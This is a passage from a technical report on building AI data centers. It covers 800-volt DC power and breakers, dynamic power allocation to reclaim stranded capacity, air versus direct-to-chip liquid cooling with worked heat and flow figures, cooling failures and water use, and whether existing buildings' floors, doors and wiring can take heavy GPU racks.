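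Some mechanical breakers can interrupt DC, but at the size Nvidia needs for each cable they may take about 20 milliseconds to do so. Solid-state breakers cut the current electronically in less than one millisecond, before it reaches its peak. Lee and colleagues list the cost, energy losses, cooling and long-term reliability of solid-state breakers as unsolved problems. Nvidia prefers solid-state breakers in the long run but expects the first systems to use mechanical ones.

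Technicians also face the risk of an arc flash, a sudden release of heat that can cause severe burns. Its energy depends on how much current flows and for how long. The converters in an 800-volt system can limit the current in a fault, so its arc flashes are not necessarily worse than those in an AC system. Huntington and Tu want regulators to accept a method for calculating that benefit, so designers can rely on it in their safety studies.

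The industry has not settled on common rules either. The Open Compute Project, where large operators share hardware designs, published version 0.3 of a specification for solid-state transformers in July 2026. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Moves 800-VDC Power Architecture From Concept to Production* lists high-resistance grounding, which limits the current that can leak to earth, among the mandatory protections. Yet Huntington and Tu compare four grounding methods and leave the choice to further studies.

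Local inspectors and maintenance crews will also need training. To reduce the danger to them, Nvidia uses a connector that cuts the power before anyone can unplug it, an idea borrowed from electric-car chargers. More than 80 companies are building equipment to the shared designs, but breakers, busways and connectors for whole halls still have to pass certification. The power rack avoids much of this because its 800-volt wiring stays within neighbouring cabinets, so makers can certify it under an existing safety standard for computing equipment.

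### What is in use in late 2026

| Equipment | Status |
|---|---|
| 480 V AC to every rack | Nvidia's standard design, in wide use |
| Power rack | Optional; Nvidia scheduled production for the third quarter of 2026 |
| Power center for a row | Planned for the third quarter of 2027 |
| Solid-state transformer for a hall | One commercial site in China; Vertiv in pilots; Nvidia expects its next generation towards 2029 |
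| Compute rack that uses 800 V internally | On Nvidia's roadmap |

The Chinese company Envision says it has the first commercial system that combines a solid-state transformer, batteries and an 800-volt supply. The system runs at a campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, and converts 10,000 volts AC directly to 800 volts DC, according to Tom's Hardware's *China deploys 'world's first' 800-volt DC power system*. A running system is stronger evidence than a product launch, but Envision has published no independent figures for efficiency or cost, and nothing on how the system performs under sustained full load, according to TechRadar's *Has China cracked the AI data center power problem?*

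Other projects are at an earlier stage. In 2025, Foxconn's 40 MW Kaohsiung-1 data center in Taiwan was among the sites planned around 800 volts. In October 2026, ServerNews described K-1, from Foxconn's subsidiary Visionbay.ai, as a reference design that operators can adopt in stages.

Operators are in no hurry to move to 800 volts, because 54-volt equipment can support more power per rack than early announcements suggested. Nvidia's current power equipment supports 330 kW per rack. The next version will keep the 54-volt busbar, but cool it with liquid, and support 570 kW. The market research firm TrendForce forecast in July that demand for power racks would rise sharply in late 2027 with Rubin Ultra, and that wide deployment would follow in 2028 (*TrendForce*, in the Ukrainian computing magazine Компьютерное Обозрение). The reported delay to Kyber could push this timeline back.

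The change in voltage therefore does little to limit how fast companies can build, because they can open a hall on 480-volt AC and add power racks later. The change has more effect on which racks the hall can take in future, particularly above about 570 kW. A builder who leaves no room for power racks or DC busways may be limited to less dense racks, but committing a whole hall to DC now could mean waiting for breakers and safety approvals.

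### Stranded power

Operators also lose computing capacity by reserving power that their racks seldom use. If they reserve each rack's maximum power, whatever the rack doesn't draw is stranded, meaning no other rack can use it.

Nvidia gave a measured example for its GB300 racks in August 2026, which Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports. An operator with a budget of 540 kW can install four racks if each reserves 135 kW. In practice, as much as 170 kW went unused:

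- The four racks drew 540 − 170 = 370 kW, an average of 92.5 kW each.
- A fifth rack with the same average would bring the total to 462.5 kW, still 77.5 kW below the budget.
- If all five drew their maximum together, they would need 675 kW, 25% over the budget.

The fifth rack is safe only if something prevents that last case. Nvidia's DSX MaxLPS, a package of design rules and software, prevents it by allocating power dynamically. The software measures how much power the GPUs and racks use, lowers the limits on those with power to spare, and raises the limits on others. When all five racks are busy, it has to keep their average power draw to 108 kW.

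Nvidia reports that in inference tests, this approach cut the power reserved for a GB200 rack from 125 kW to 90 kW without reducing its output, which would allow 39% more racks. A second test cut it from 136 kW to 101 kW, allowing 35% more. Nvidia's post attributes the second result to Vera Rubin, but Tom's Hardware attributes it to the older GB300 and notes that Nvidia shared no measured results for Rubin. GB300 is more likely because Nvidia's documentation gives a maximum of 227 kW for a Vera Rubin rack.

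Nvidia projects that a given site could hold up to 40% more Rubin GPUs, partly because warmer cooling water leaves more power for computing. The company says a 100 MW site could hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which is 2.5 kW per GPU including cooling. A rack at maximum power needs about 3.2 kW per GPU before cooling, so the plan works only if the racks stay well below their maximum.

Training leaves much less power to reclaim. Ardestani and colleagues at Meta put the stranded power at 5 to 10% on a 150 MW site with 83,000 GB200 GPUs, mainly because different kinds of racks loaded the switchboards unevenly. Their dynamic system recovered enough of it to raise the cluster's output by about 2%.

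They gained more by limiting each GPU to 960 watts in the plan, rather than its maximum of 1,200. This reduced each GPU's performance by only about 4% but made room for 86,000 GPUs instead of 74,000, raising the site's expected output by about 11%.

| Method | Work | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Power limits on Google's servers | Cloud | 9 to 25% more equipment on the same supply |
| Power limits on Microsoft Azure's servers | Cloud | 12% more, up from 6% with earlier methods |
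| Lower GPU limit at Meta | Training | About 11% more output, as planned |
| Dynamic limits at Meta | Training | About 2% more output |
| Nvidia's MaxLPS | Inference | 35 to 39% more racks |

The cloud figures come from *A Theory of Probabilistic Power Provisioning for Data Centers* (2026). Operators have shared power in this way for years, but an error can have worse consequences at an AI site because if the software slows one GPU in a training job, the others have to wait for it. Meta therefore spreads any reduction across all the GPUs on an overloaded circuit and protects the largest jobs where it can.

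The software also has to act before a breaker trips. Meta's main switchboards can run at 1.2 times their rated power for about 45 seconds, so its system averages readings over seven seconds and begins to lower the limits at 97% of the rating. If a server loses contact with the controller, it returns to a safe limit.

Nvidia's software is less mature. It is a developer preview, and Nvidia warns against using it in production except in an authorised collaboration. It responds to emergencies only on a best-effort basis and does not replace breakers or other electrical protection.

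Dynamic allocation can provide more computing from a site's existing grid connection, though it doesn't speed up construction. To use it fully, a builder has to plan from the start for spare rack positions, network capacity and cooling for the extra machines. Each rack's wiring and cooling must still handle that rack's maximum power.

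## Why does air cooling give out, and what does liquid cooling require?

A 120 kW rack needs about 6.6 cubic metres of cooling air every second. Water can carry away the same heat at 2.9 litres a second, through a pipe about four centimetres wide. Liquid cooling makes dense racks possible, but it adds pumps, pipes and thousands of connectors that can fail. If the coolant stops, the chips can overheat within seconds.

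### How much heat air can carry

The heat that a stream of air or water removes each second follows a simple formula:

heat = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

Specific heat is the energy that warms one kilogram by one degree Celsius, about 1,005 joules for air and 4,186 for water. If air warms by 15°C on its way through a 120 kW rack, the mass flow must be:

120,000 ÷ (1,005 × 15) = 8.0 kg per second

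A cubic metre of air weighs about 1.2 kg, so the required airflow is 6.6 cubic metres per second. If water is used instead and warms by 10°C, the required flow is 120,000 ÷ (4,186 × 10), or 2.9 kg per second. Water holds about four times as much heat per kilogram as air and is more than 800 times as dense, so for the same temperature rise, a litre of water carries about 3,500 times as much heat as a litre of air.

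| Rack power | Airflow, warming by 15°C | Average air speed | Water flow, warming by 10°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kW | 0.28 m³/s | 0.2 m/s | 0.12 litres/s |
| 40 kW | 2.2 m³/s | 1.7 m/s | 0.96 litres/s |
| 120 kW | 6.6 m³/s | 5.1 m/s | 2.9 litres/s |
| 190 kW | 10.5 m³/s | 8.1 m/s | 4.5 litres/s |

The air speeds are for a completely open rack front of 1.3 square metres. Servers block much of that area, so the air inside moves considerably faster.

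Fan power grows with the cube of fan speed, so moving three times as much air through the same openings takes 27 times the power. If the fans in a 40 kW rack used 4 kW, they would need 108 kW to push enough air through the same rack to cool 120 kW. Doubling a fan's speed also adds about 15 decibels, which people hear as nearly three times as loud.

Latif, Shafique and colleagues (2025), in *Cooling Matters*, compared air and liquid cooling on two servers with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs each. At full load, the air-cooled server drew 8.16 kW and the liquid-cooled one 6.99 kW, 14% less. Across eight AI training jobs, liquid cooling saved an average of 980 watts per server, of which only 148 watts came from the GPUs. Most of the rest was probably fan power, though the air-cooled server also had a larger processor. The liquid-cooled GPUs ran 17% faster in a stress test, but the training jobs finished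 only 1.4% sooner on average. Latif works for Johnson Controls, which sells cooling equipment.

### Heat at the chip

Even with enough air in the room, heat has to leave each chip through a very small surface. AI chips give off up to 106 watts per square centimetre, according to *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (Ko, Sur and colleagues, 2026). A 2 kW kitchen hotplate 20 cm across gives off about 6 watts per square centimetre.

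A chip's temperature equals the coolant's temperature plus the chip's power multiplied by the thermal resistance between them. For a 1,000-watt GPU, each 0.01°C per watt of resistance adds 10°C. Air is a poor conductor, so an air-cooled chip needs a tall block of metal fins to keep the resistance low. Those fins take up space that designers want for more chips. Business Today's *NVIDIA says its new liquid cooling system can reduce water and energy* (2026) reports that full liquid cooling let Nvidia shrink equipment from six rack units to two.

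So spreading the servers out only partly solves the problem. In *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling*, a report from Uptime Institute's research unit, Davis and Bizo (2023) expected the power of individual chips, more than rack density, to bring liquid cooling into ordinary data centers.

Published limits for air cooling range from about 20 to 50 kW per rack, well below 120 kW. Davis and Bizo say that racks above 20 kW can be costly or impractical to cool with air, and Zhou (2026), in *Cooling Becomes AI's Bottleneck and How Chinese Manufacturers Are Breaking In*, puts the maximum at 20 to 30 kW. Much of the range comes from different assumptions about temperature. An airflow of 2 cubic metres per second removes 24 kW if the air warms by 10°C, and 48 kW if it warms by 20°C. Operators can go higher if they accept hotter exhaust air, louder fans, half-empty racks and higher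 costs.

### Direct-to-chip cooling, step by step

Cooling starts at the cold plates, which are metal plates on the chips. Tiny channels inside them give the coolant a large surface from which to pick up heat. The usual coolant is water with about 25% propylene glycol, which slows the growth of bacteria and protects against freezing.

Hoses connect the cold plates to two manifolds, vertical pipes at the back of the rack with a branch for each tray. One manifold supplies cool liquid and the other collects the warmed liquid. Each tray joins them through quick connectors, whose valves close automatically when a technician pulls the tray out. A Blackwell NVL72 rack has 27 compute and switch trays, so it needs at least 54 of these connections, and a hall of 100 such racks needs at least 5,400.

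The manifolds lead to the CDU, which pumps and filters the coolant. Its separate loops let the operator use very clean coolant in the narrow channels and ordinary treated water in the rest of the building. A small CDU fits inside the rack, and Supermicro's datasheet *Liquid Cooling Components* lists models for 100 and 250 kW. Larger units stand in the row or along the wall. Vertiv pairs three of them with a 4 MW block of computers, so each handles about 1.3 MW, or the liquid-cooled part of about 11 Blackwell racks.

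Finally, the building's water releases the heat outdoors, through either a chiller or a dry cooler. A dry cooler is a large radiator with fans, and it has no refrigeration and evaporates no water. It can only cool the water to slightly above the temperature of the outside air. Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, suggests a gap of 5°C as a rule of thumb. Ko and colleagues assume another 2°C across the CDU. On a day of 38°C, the temperatures would be:

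- The dry cooler supplies water at 43°C.
- The CDU supplies coolant to the rack at 45°C.
- The coolant leaves the rack at 55°C, after warming by 10°C.
- The building's water returns to the dry cooler at about 53°C.

Schulz and Ye (2026), who work for the data center rental company Equinix, point out in *The Anatomy of a Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling System* that the customer, the server maker and the building's owner all have to agree on these temperatures, as well as on pressure and flow. In an air-cooled hall, the owner only has to deliver cool air to the front of the rack.

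### The heat that still leaves by air

Cold plates usually cover only the hottest parts of a server. According to Davis and Bizo, they remove 70 to 80% of its heat and leave the rest to air, which can remove it cheaply. The share removed by liquid is higher in AI racks. Zhou reports that a Blackwell rack from Hewlett Packard Enterprise gives off 132 kW, of which liquid removes 115 kW and air 17 kW. That 17 kW is more than three ordinary racks give off, and a hall with 100 of these AI racks still needs 1.7 MW of air cooling.

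Vera Rubin racks draw more than 190 kW and contain no fans, according to Zhou. Some heat still escapes into the room from warm surfaces. If 5% of the heat escaped, the share Ko and colleagues assume in their model, each rack would release nearly 10 kW into the air. The storage and network racks elsewhere in the hall mostly need air cooling too.

### Other ways to use liquid

A rear-door heat exchanger is a radiator that replaces the back door of a rack. The servers keep their fans, and cold water in the door removes heat from the exhaust air before it reaches the room. This suits air-cooled servers in a hall whose air conditioners are too weak, but it doesn't help heat leave the chip. Some operators combine it with cold plates. Colovore, a data center company in California, offers up to 250 kW per rack this way, according to DatacenterDynamics' *How liquid cooling impacts uptime thinking*.

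In immersion cooling, operators submerge whole servers in a liquid that does not conduct electricity. The liquid removes almost all the heat, but technicians have to lift servers out of the tank to repair them, and the liquid must not damage plastics or circuit boards. Ko and colleagues add that tanks are expensive and hard to fit into existing halls.

Cold plates and tanks also come in two-phase versions, in which the liquid boils on the hot parts and condenses elsewhere. A typical fluorinated coolant absorbs about 90 kilojoules per kilogram when it boils, compared with 11 when it warms by 10°C, so a much smaller flow can remove the same heat. Two-phase tanks lose vapour when technicians open them. Many of their fluids are also PFAS, a group of very long-lasting chemicals, and *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) calls PFAS regulation a critical obstacle. Sealed two-phase cold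 plates need less fluid and lose less of it, but the same rules could affect them.

| Method | What it handles | Time until chips are affected if the coolant pump fails | Where operators use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room air | About 20 to 50 kW per rack | No coolant pump | Most data centers |
| Rear-door exchanger | Exhaust heat of air-cooled racks | Depends on the room's air conditioning | Crowded or older halls |
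| Single-phase cold plates | More than 200 kW per rack | Seconds | Most new dense AI racks |
| Two-phase cold plates | Very hot chips | 30 to 60 seconds | Early commercial systems |
| Single-phase immersion tank | Almost all of a server's heat | Minutes | Mainly technical computing |
| Two-phase immersion tank | Almost all of a server's heat | Varies with the design | Few sites |

Davis and Bizo estimated these times. Single-phase cold plates have the shortest time but have become standard because they fit ordinary racks and server makers sell complete systems. They also have plenty of room to improve. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026) cites a laboratory design that removed up to 3,000 watts per square centimetre with water, about 28 times what today's AI chips give off.

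### Why warm water can replace chillers

Water at 45°C sounds too warm to cool anything, but it is well below the temperature of a busy chip. In January 2026, Jensen Huang said that Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks would accept water at 45°C and that "no water chillers are necessary for data centers", as Fierce Network's *Supercomputers can stay chill with hot water says Nvidia* reports. Shares in the cooling manufacturers Modine, Johnson Controls and Trane fell by more than 5% shortly afterwards, according to Haddon, in *What does NVIDIA Rubin really mean for data centre cooling?*

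Huang's claim holds for most places and most hours. Zhang and colleagues modelled cooling in 57 cities to find the lowest coolant temperature at which a site could do without chillers for 99.5% of the year. With dry coolers, 45°C was enough for 77% of the world's land area, and 49°C was enough in every climate zone. With evaporative cooling, 33°C was enough. Only Abu Dhabi needed more, at 50°C for dry coolers and 34°C for evaporative ones.

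The remaining hours are a problem because they are the hottest. According to NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, sites in some climates might need chillers for about 1% of the year, or 88 hours. For those hours, the operator has to install chillers, spray water into the air entering the dry coolers, or slow the computers down. Chillers that run for only 88 hours use little energy, but they cost almost as much to buy as ones that run all summer, and the site's grid connection must be able to power them.

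Chillers can use a large part of that connection's capacity. A chiller that moves four units of heat for each unit of electricity would draw 25 MW to remove 100 MW of heat. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, cooling without chillers uses about 5 to 6 MW. A site that could avoid chillers even on the hottest afternoon might have nearly 20 MW more for computers from the same connection.

Most sites will keep some chillers anyway. Equipment that is still cooled by air needs room air at around 25°C, which a dry cooler can't provide in summer. In the Blackwell example, though, chillers would have to remove only 17 of every 132 kW of heat. A landlord also has to plan for tenants whose equipment needs colder water. Uptime Institute replied to Huang in *Next-gen GPUs may not need chillers — but data centers do* (2026).

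Operators may also choose colder coolant to get more from their chips. Uptime Institute notes in *Fewer operators cite sustainability as DLC driver* (2025) that faster chips and cooling without chillers tend to be opposing aims. Warm chips leak more current, so they draw more power for the same work. Zhang and colleagues accounted for this leakage in current GPUs with evaporative cooling and found that total energy use was lowest with coolant at 31°C in Hong Kong and 21°C in San Francisco. Above those temperatures, warmer coolant still lowered the PUE, but the chips' extra power draw outweighed the savings. It is not yet clear how much this applies to Rubin.

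### What liquid cooling does to PUE

Zhang and colleagues estimate that liquid cooling uses 25 to 56% less cooling energy than air cooling at typical temperatures, and that the best sites could reach a PUE of 1.07 to 1.08, assuming a UPS with 99% efficiency. Ko and colleagues assume 94% efficiency and get a PUE of 1.25 for a site with 45°C water, down from 1.43 with air. They also report a 38% cut in the site's total energy use, but the lower PUE alone would cut it by only 13%. The servers would have to use 29% less energy to explain the rest, which is twice the saving Latif and colleagues measured.

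PUE can get worse even when total power use falls, because it counts the fans inside servers as computing equipment. Suppose each of the two H100 servers needed another 1 kW for cooling and electrical losses. The air-cooled server would need 9.16 kW in total, a PUE of 1.12. The liquid-cooled one would need 7.99 kW, which is 13% less power, but its PUE would be 1.14.

### Water use

Liquid cooling does not in itself use much water. The coolant and the building's water circulate in closed loops, and only the outdoor equipment evaporates any. Masanet estimates that filling the chilled-water loop of a site with 100 MW of IT power takes about 0.5 to 1.5 million litres. That is as much as three to eight American homes use indoors in a year.

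Cooling towers use far more water. Evaporating a litre of water removes about 0.67 kWh of heat, so a site that released all its heat this way would evaporate about 1.5 litres per kWh. Zhang and colleagues found a range of 0.38 to 2.63 litres per kWh of IT energy, with a median of 1.2. The highest values are in hot, dry places, and chillers add to the total because the tower must also remove the heat they produce. At the median, a 100 MW site at full power would use 2.9 million litres a day, as much as about 5,600 homes use indoors. Neither figure includes water used by power stations.

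Operators can cut water use sharply by spraying only in hot weather. When Zhang and colleagues raised the outdoor temperature threshold for spraying from 1°C to 20°C, median water use fell by 70%. With a 30°C threshold, it fell by 98%.

Dry cooling used to take more electricity because the water had to be cold, so chillers had to run in warm weather. Zhang and colleagues found that, with warm coolant, dry coolers had a lower PUE than evaporative systems in about three-quarters of the combinations of climate and temperature they tested. This result depends partly on their assumption that the evaporative systems run their spray pumps all the time. Even so, an AI site with racks that run on 45°C coolant can avoid most water use in much of the world without using much more power. Many older sites can't, because their servers need colder air or water.

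### What happens when cooling fails

An air-cooled hall can usually go without cooling for up to a minute during a power cut, because the room and its contents take time to warm up. Most data centers therefore run their computers on batteries but leave the cooling off until the generators start. With cold plates, this arrangement would leave the computers producing heat while the coolant pumps were stopped.

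Estimates of how long the chips can run after cooling fails range from less than a second to almost a minute. Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* gives the shortest estimate, but Vertiv wrote it to sell backup power for pumps. Davis and Bizo say "seconds", and an experiment in *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers* found that a cooling failure could shut a data center down in less than a minute.

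A rough calculation suggests that a chip would take several seconds to reach its temperature limit if coolant stopped flowing. Suppose the cold plate contains half a kilogram of copper and 50 millilitres of coolant, which together absorb about 400 joules for each degree they warm. A 1,000-watt chip would heat them by 2.5°C per second. The chip would reach its limit after 16 seconds if it started 40°C below it, or after 8 seconds if warmer coolant meant it started only 20°C below. A 2,000-watt chip would take half as long.

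Chips slow down or switch off before they melt, so the usual result is a lost training step or a stopped job, though Vertiv warns that nearby memory and power components may have less protection. Keeping the pumps running takes little backup power. Vertiv sizes the backup supply for the CDUs of a 4 MW block at 90 to 120 kVA, about 2 to 3% of the block's power. While the pumps run, the building's water can absorb heat. Masanet's figures for filling the loop imply about 5 to 15 litres per kilowatt of IT power, which would warm by 10°C in roughly 3 to 10 minutes, normally long enough for generators to start.

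Leaks happen without warning. Davis and Bizo rate a water leak inside a server as a low to moderate risk that rises with the number of connections and the amount of maintenance. Water can destroy the server and drip onto those below, and repairs may require shutting down every machine on the loop. One safeguard is to keep the coolant below atmospheric pressure, so that a crack draws air in instead of letting water out.

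Corrosion and clogging develop more slowly. If the coolant's protective additives break down, metal parts corrode, and the particles collect in filters and in the narrow channels of the cold plates. Less coolant then reaches the chip, which runs hotter. Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026) also lists faulty pumps, motor drives and controllers as causes of failure. In some early CDUs, the failure of one valve, pump or controller could stop a whole loop, according to Data Center Post. With a 1.3 MW unit, that would stop about 800 GPUs. Builders can avoid this with spare pumps and CDUs, and before a unit enters service, engineers now test how well a second pump takes over, as ASME's *Critical Cool Down* describes.

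Little public evidence shows how often these failures happen. Davis and Bizo based their ratings on interviews, and much of the other material comes from companies that sell protection against such failures. Colovore says its first liquid-cooled site has run for more than a decade without an outage, which shows that reliable operation is possible but not that it is typical.

### Does cooling delay new sites?

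Liquid cooling is now standard in new AI halls but still uncommon elsewhere. Uptime Institute's cooling survey (2025) found that most operators still relied on air, and many named a lack of common standards as a barrier. Yet Shen Wang of the research firm Omdia said in April 2026 that liquid cooling capacity had matched air cooling capacity in 2025 and would be double by the end of 2026 (Robb, 2026, *AI Demand Is Forcing a Rethink of Data Center Power, Cooling*). Both can be true, because a few companies build very large AI sites while thousands of operators run small ones. Omdia's longer forecasts, also reported by Robb, are less convincing because a fivefold rise in liquid-cooled chips by 2030 is hard to reconcile with a 44-fold rise in cold plate shipments.

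Manufacturers have expanded quickly. Sales of cooling equipment rose by almost 50% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to the market research firm Dell'Oro (Компьютерное Обозрение, *Dell’Oro*). Larger companies have also been buying specialists. Ecolab, for example, plans to buy the cold-plate maker CoolIT. In November, suppliers were still building capacity beyond their customers' forecasts (Stevens, 2026, *Liquid cooling supply chain demands mean building past forecasts*).

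Zhou calls cooling a bottleneck for AI on the evidence that air cooling is no longer enough, but he doesn't show that sites are waiting for liquid cooling equipment. Accounts of late projects mostly give other causes. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ* (2026) lists shortages of transformers, switchgear and batteries in the United States, and Dell'Oro lists access to electricity as the main challenge, followed by permits and local opposition. These lists don't rule out shortages of particular pumps or connectors, but they suggest that cooling equipment seldom determines when a large site opens.

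Buyers have little financial reason to wait for cooling equipment. Dell'Oro put worldwide sales of all data center power, cooling and rack equipment at $12 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Nvidia's data center revenue was about nine times that in the quarter that ended in October. Builders spend so much more on chips that they can afford to order CDUs early or pay extra for fast delivery.

Late changes to the design are a more likely source of delay. Phill Lawson-Shanks of Aligned Data Centers told a conference in April that one customer had asked for 50% more power partway through construction, and Aligned had to rework the project to add enough cooling and find more power from the grid. Aligned buys equipment in bulk two and a half years ahead, which protects it from shortages but means committing to pumps and pipes before it knows exactly which racks they will cool.

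## Can existing buildings hold these racks?

Many data centers could take a few AI racks after upgrades to the floor, wiring and cooling, but few could take a hall full of them, because the building would run out of electricity with most of its floor still empty. Companies that train the largest models mostly put up new buildings, so this mainly affects enterprises with their own data centers and colocation companies, which rent out space in theirs.

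### Weight on the floor

Hewlett Packard Enterprise, or HPE, gives a filled weight of 3,300 pounds (1,497 kg) for its version of Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack. The rack is 0.6 metres wide and 1.068 metres deep, so it covers 0.64 square metres:

1,497 kg ÷ 0.64 m² = about 2,340 kg per square metre

If the weight rested evenly on four casters, each would carry 374 kg.

Structural engineers check distributed loads and point loads separately. A distributed load is the weight averaged over an area, and it determines whether the slab and beams can carry the equipment. A point load is the weight on one small spot, such as under a caster, and it can break a floor panel even if the slab underneath is strong enough.

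The average floor load falls once the aisles are included. In an example from Linwood (2023), *Design Parameters for Data Center Facilities*, 20 racks stand on 30 square metres of floor, and each weighs 3,300 pounds, the same as HPE's. With the cables, raised floor and a maintenance crew included, the load averages about 1,170 kg per square metre.

| Floor | Distributed load it can carry (kg/m²) |
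|---|---|
| Ordinary office | 250 to 510 |
| US minimum standard for computer rooms | 490 |
| Open Compute guideline for colocation, "acceptable" | 730 |
| Open Compute guideline for colocation, "optimum" | 1,220 |
| Typical colocation hall | 1,220 to 1,530 |
| Intel's 2012 advice for dense halls | 1,710 |
| High-density AI zone | 2,000 to 3,100 |

A row of GB300 racks weighs more than twice what the US minimum allows for, but the floor of a typical colocation hall could be just strong enough to carry it. Linwood gives the US minimum and Intel's figure. *Colocation Facility Guidelines for Deployment of Open Racks* (Dansie, De Kruijf and colleagues, 2020) gives the Open Compute values, and the rest come from the engineering firm gbc engineers.

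Raised floors are often the weaker part. They are removable panels on short metal legs, with space underneath for cables and cold air. IBM advises customers to check that a single panel can hold a third of a rack's weight, or about 500 kg for a GB300 rack. Common panels can hold roughly 450 to 1,100 kg concentrated at one point, so the weakest would fail. *Retrofit & Modernization Strategies*, from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, suggests stronger supports or steel plates for racks above 1,500 kg.

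Some racks are already heavier. HPE lists another liquid-cooled model at 4,161 pounds, a load of about 2,730 kg per square metre. AMD's Helios weighs nearly 7,000 pounds, according to Lyall's *AMD at CES*. Helios is twice as wide as a standard rack, which AMD says reduces its weight density. If it measures 1.2 metres by 1.2 metres, the load is about 2,200 kg per square metre, slightly less than the GB300's. But AMD's *Data Center Design Guide* calls raised floors increasingly impractical for racks above 6,500 pounds, which would include Helios.

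Concrete slabs on the ground avoid most of these difficulties because the soil supports them. An upper storey has to carry the load between its columns, so its limit is harder to raise. An operator can still lower the average load by spreading the racks out. Placing one GB300 rack in every third position would add about 340 kg per square metre on average, which is below even the US minimum, but an engineer would have to check the load under each rack.

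### Doors, ramps and lifts

AI racks usually arrive fully assembled, because the manufacturer tests the whole rack before shipping it. Dansie and colleagues call for doorways at least 2.3 metres high and 0.9 metres wide. Lenovo's GB300 rack is 2.294 metres tall and would clear a doorway of the minimum height by 6 millimetres. HPE lists its own at 2.495 metres, too tall to fit through upright.

Dansie and colleagues also warn that a 1,500 kg rack is very difficult to push up a ramp steeper than 1 in 12. Even at that gradient, the crew has to push with a force equal to the weight of 125 kg, plus friction. Goods lifts must be able to carry the rack, its packaging and the people moving it.

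Taking the trays out makes a rack much lighter. Lenovo's 18 compute trays weigh 29 kg each and its nine switch trays 17 kg each, for a total of 675 kg. Without them, a rack as heavy as HPE's would weigh about 820 kg. Technicians would then have to refit the trays on site and test the rack again, which would lose much of the advantage of factory assembly.

### Refilling a 10 MW hall

Suppose a hall has 10 MW of IT power and 1,000 positions for 10 kW racks. That is enough power for 76 AI racks at 130 kW each. But in Epoch AI's breakdown, network switches, storage and management computers take about an eighth of the IT power, which leaves enough for 67 AI racks. The remaining 1.29 MW could supply up to 129 ordinary racks for that other equipment.

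| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI racks | None | 67 |
| Ordinary 10 kW racks | 1,000 | 129 |
| Empty positions | None | 804 |
| GPUs | None | 4,824 |
| Total weight, with ordinary racks at 500 kg | 500 tonnes | 165 tonnes |
| Heat removed by air | 10 MW | 2.2 MW |
| Heat removed by liquid | None | 7.8 MW |
| CDUs | None | 9, plus spares |

About 80% of the positions are empty, and the equipment weighs a third of what it did before. Filling all 1,000 positions with AI racks would take 130 MW. The heat figures use Lenovo's estimate that liquid removes 90% of a GB300 rack's heat. The number of CDUs is based on HPE's limit of eight racks per 1.3 MW unit.

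**Pipework.** Warmer coolant needs wider pipes because more of it has to flow through each rack. Lenovo specifies 59 litres a minute per rack for coolant supplied at 25°C, and 177 litres at 45°C. For 67 racks, that is 66 or 198 litres a second. A single main pipe carrying all of it at two metres a second would need to be about 20 cm wide for the cooler supply and 35 cm for the warmer one. An old building with chillers can therefore use smaller pipes, but its electricity bill will be higher.

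A hall without a water supply can use units that transfer heat from the coolant to the room's air. Supermicro's *SuperCluster GB200 NVL72* offers 180 kW and 240 kW versions. In principle, the hall's 10 MW of air cooling could handle all 67 racks if they stood far enough apart. ASHRAE advises against this method at scale because it is inefficient, but it suits a company that wants only one or two racks.

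**Busways.** HPE recommends busways that can supply 192 kW to each GB300 rack, to cover brief peaks. A row of 20 old racks needed 200 kW, so its busway could feed just one AI rack. The busways in the 50 old rows could therefore feed 50 AI racks, and the other 17 AI racks would need new busways. HPE's power cables are for 400 or 480 volts, so a hall wired for 208 volts would need new power distribution throughout.

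**Backup.** The existing batteries and generators already cover 10 MW of computers. The coolant pumps now need battery backup too, about 200 to 260 kVA for this hall based on Vertiv's sizing.

Cooling is the first obstacle, because the hall cannot run even one of these racks without a coolant loop or a unit that transfers heat to the air. Once the operator has fixed the cooling and the wiring, total power limits the hall to 67 racks. HPE gives a peak of about 155 kW per rack, and training makes the racks peak together. If the operator reserved 155 kW for each rack instead of relying on batteries and capacitors to absorb the peaks, the hall could hold only 56.

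### Retrofit or new building?

Chris Brown, chief technical officer of Uptime Institute, said that most retrofits would mean "bulldozing the building and starting over from scratch", according to Slashdot's *Racks of AI Chips Are Too Damn Heavy*, a summary of a report in The Verge. Weight alone does not justify such a broad claim, since the total load in the example hall falls. The claim is more convincing for a hall that must hold AI racks in every position, or one with weak upper floors.

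In December 2022, Meta paused construction of an $800 million data center in Temple, Texas, to redesign it for AI. By April 2023 it had torn down the partly built hall, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Temple*. DCD's *How Meta redesigned its data centers for the AI era* reports that Meta also cancelled other projects that already had workers on site. Meta expected the new design to cost 31% less and take half the time to build, according to Construction Dive.

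The redesign still took Meta a long time. Satellite images showed the first two buildings at Temple looking complete in November 2025, 31 months after the demolition. Epoch AI estimates that the site has 178 MW of IT power and cost $6.7 billion, or about $38 million per megawatt. Most of the $6.7 billion must be for computing equipment, given the original budget of $800 million. A company can afford to scrap an unsuitable building when the chips cost so much more than the building does.

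The same arithmetic can favour a retrofit if it is quicker. At Temple's cost per megawatt, a 10 MW AI hall would cost about $380 million. Spread over five years of use, that is roughly $6 million for each month the hall stands idle. An owner with spare power could therefore justify spending several million dollars on plates, pipes and busways to open a few months sooner.

Conversions are slower if other customers' computers are still running in the building. Linwood notes that structural work then needs dust barriers, vibration limits, and staff to watch for fire while the alarms are off. ASHRAE adds that old wiring drawings are often wrong, and that retrofits fail more often because staff lack experience with liquid cooling than because the engineering is unsound. ASHRAE's *Integrated Design Principles* cites a successful example, a supercomputing center in Maui that added warm-water cooling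 to an existing hall without a full rebuild.

Surveys of liquid cooling may overstate readiness, because many operators who have it may still be unable to run a 130 kW rack. Kleyman reports that 36% of respondents to AFCOM's 2026 survey already had liquid cooling and another 28% planned to add it within one to two years. But rear-door heat exchangers were among the most common types, and according to AMD's guide, these handle at most 50 to 80 kW per rack.

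### Buildings designed around the racks

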